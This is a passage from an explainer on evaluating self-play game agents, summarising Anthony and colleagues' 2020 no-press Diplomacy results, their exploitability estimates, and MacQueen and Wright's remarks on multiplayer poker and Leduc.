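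Diplomacy is a much harder test, because its seven players need one another's help to win. They move armies and fleets around a map of Europe at the same time, and a unit can support another player's attack or defence. In *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration*, Anthony, Eccles and colleagues (2020) trained agents for the version without messages. Their three main methods, IBR, FPPI-1 and FPPI-2, improve an agent by having it respond to earlier versions of itself.

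The table gives the average score of one agent playing against six copies of a single agent. Seven identical agents would average 14.3 per cent each. DipNet is an older agent that imitates human players.

| Single agent | Against six DipNet agents | Against six FPPI-2 agents |
|---|---|---|
| FPPI-1 | 26.4% | 4.5% |
| IBR | 20.7% | 10.9% |
| FPPI-2 | 19.4% | 12.7% |

The agents rank in exactly opposite orders against the two sets of opponents, and the differences are too large to be sampling error. Anthony and colleagues therefore also estimated exploitability by having one adversary play against six copies of the tested agent. The adversary looks one turn ahead. It samples possible moves for itself and likely moves for the others, then picks the move that a trained network rates highest on average.

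The strongest adversaries won 48 per cent of the time, more than three times the share an identical agent would win. Like the trained adversaries in Go, they give only a lower bound on exploitability. For the IBR agent, the estimate rose from 0.16 to 0.34 when the adversary sampled four sets of opponents' moves instead of one, so a more thorough search might well have found stronger adversaries.

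This test also differs from the worst case for a single agent. It measures how well one outsider can do among six copies of an agent, but a developer may want to know how badly one copy could do among six outsiders. Anthony and colleagues warn that agents could get a low exploitability score without playing well, by all following prearranged moves and "uniting to defeat any deviator". Such agents would look robust among copies of themselves, but one of them alone among strangers might do very badly.

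Self-play has been more successful in multiplayer poker. MacQueen and Wright cite a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm that beat professional players at multiplayer Texas hold 'em in 2019, although no theory guaranteed its performance against new opponents. Anthony and colleagues suggest that poker may be easier than Diplomacy because players often fold early until only two remain and the rules strictly prohibit collusion, so interactions among many players matter less.

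MacQueen and Wright conjecture that good poker players keep to a part of the game that is close to a stable sum of pair games. Full-size hold 'em is too large for them to check this directly, so their evidence comes from Leduc. Even if they are right, the program would be protected only against opponents who also keep to that part of the game, and two players who secretly share their cards might leave it.
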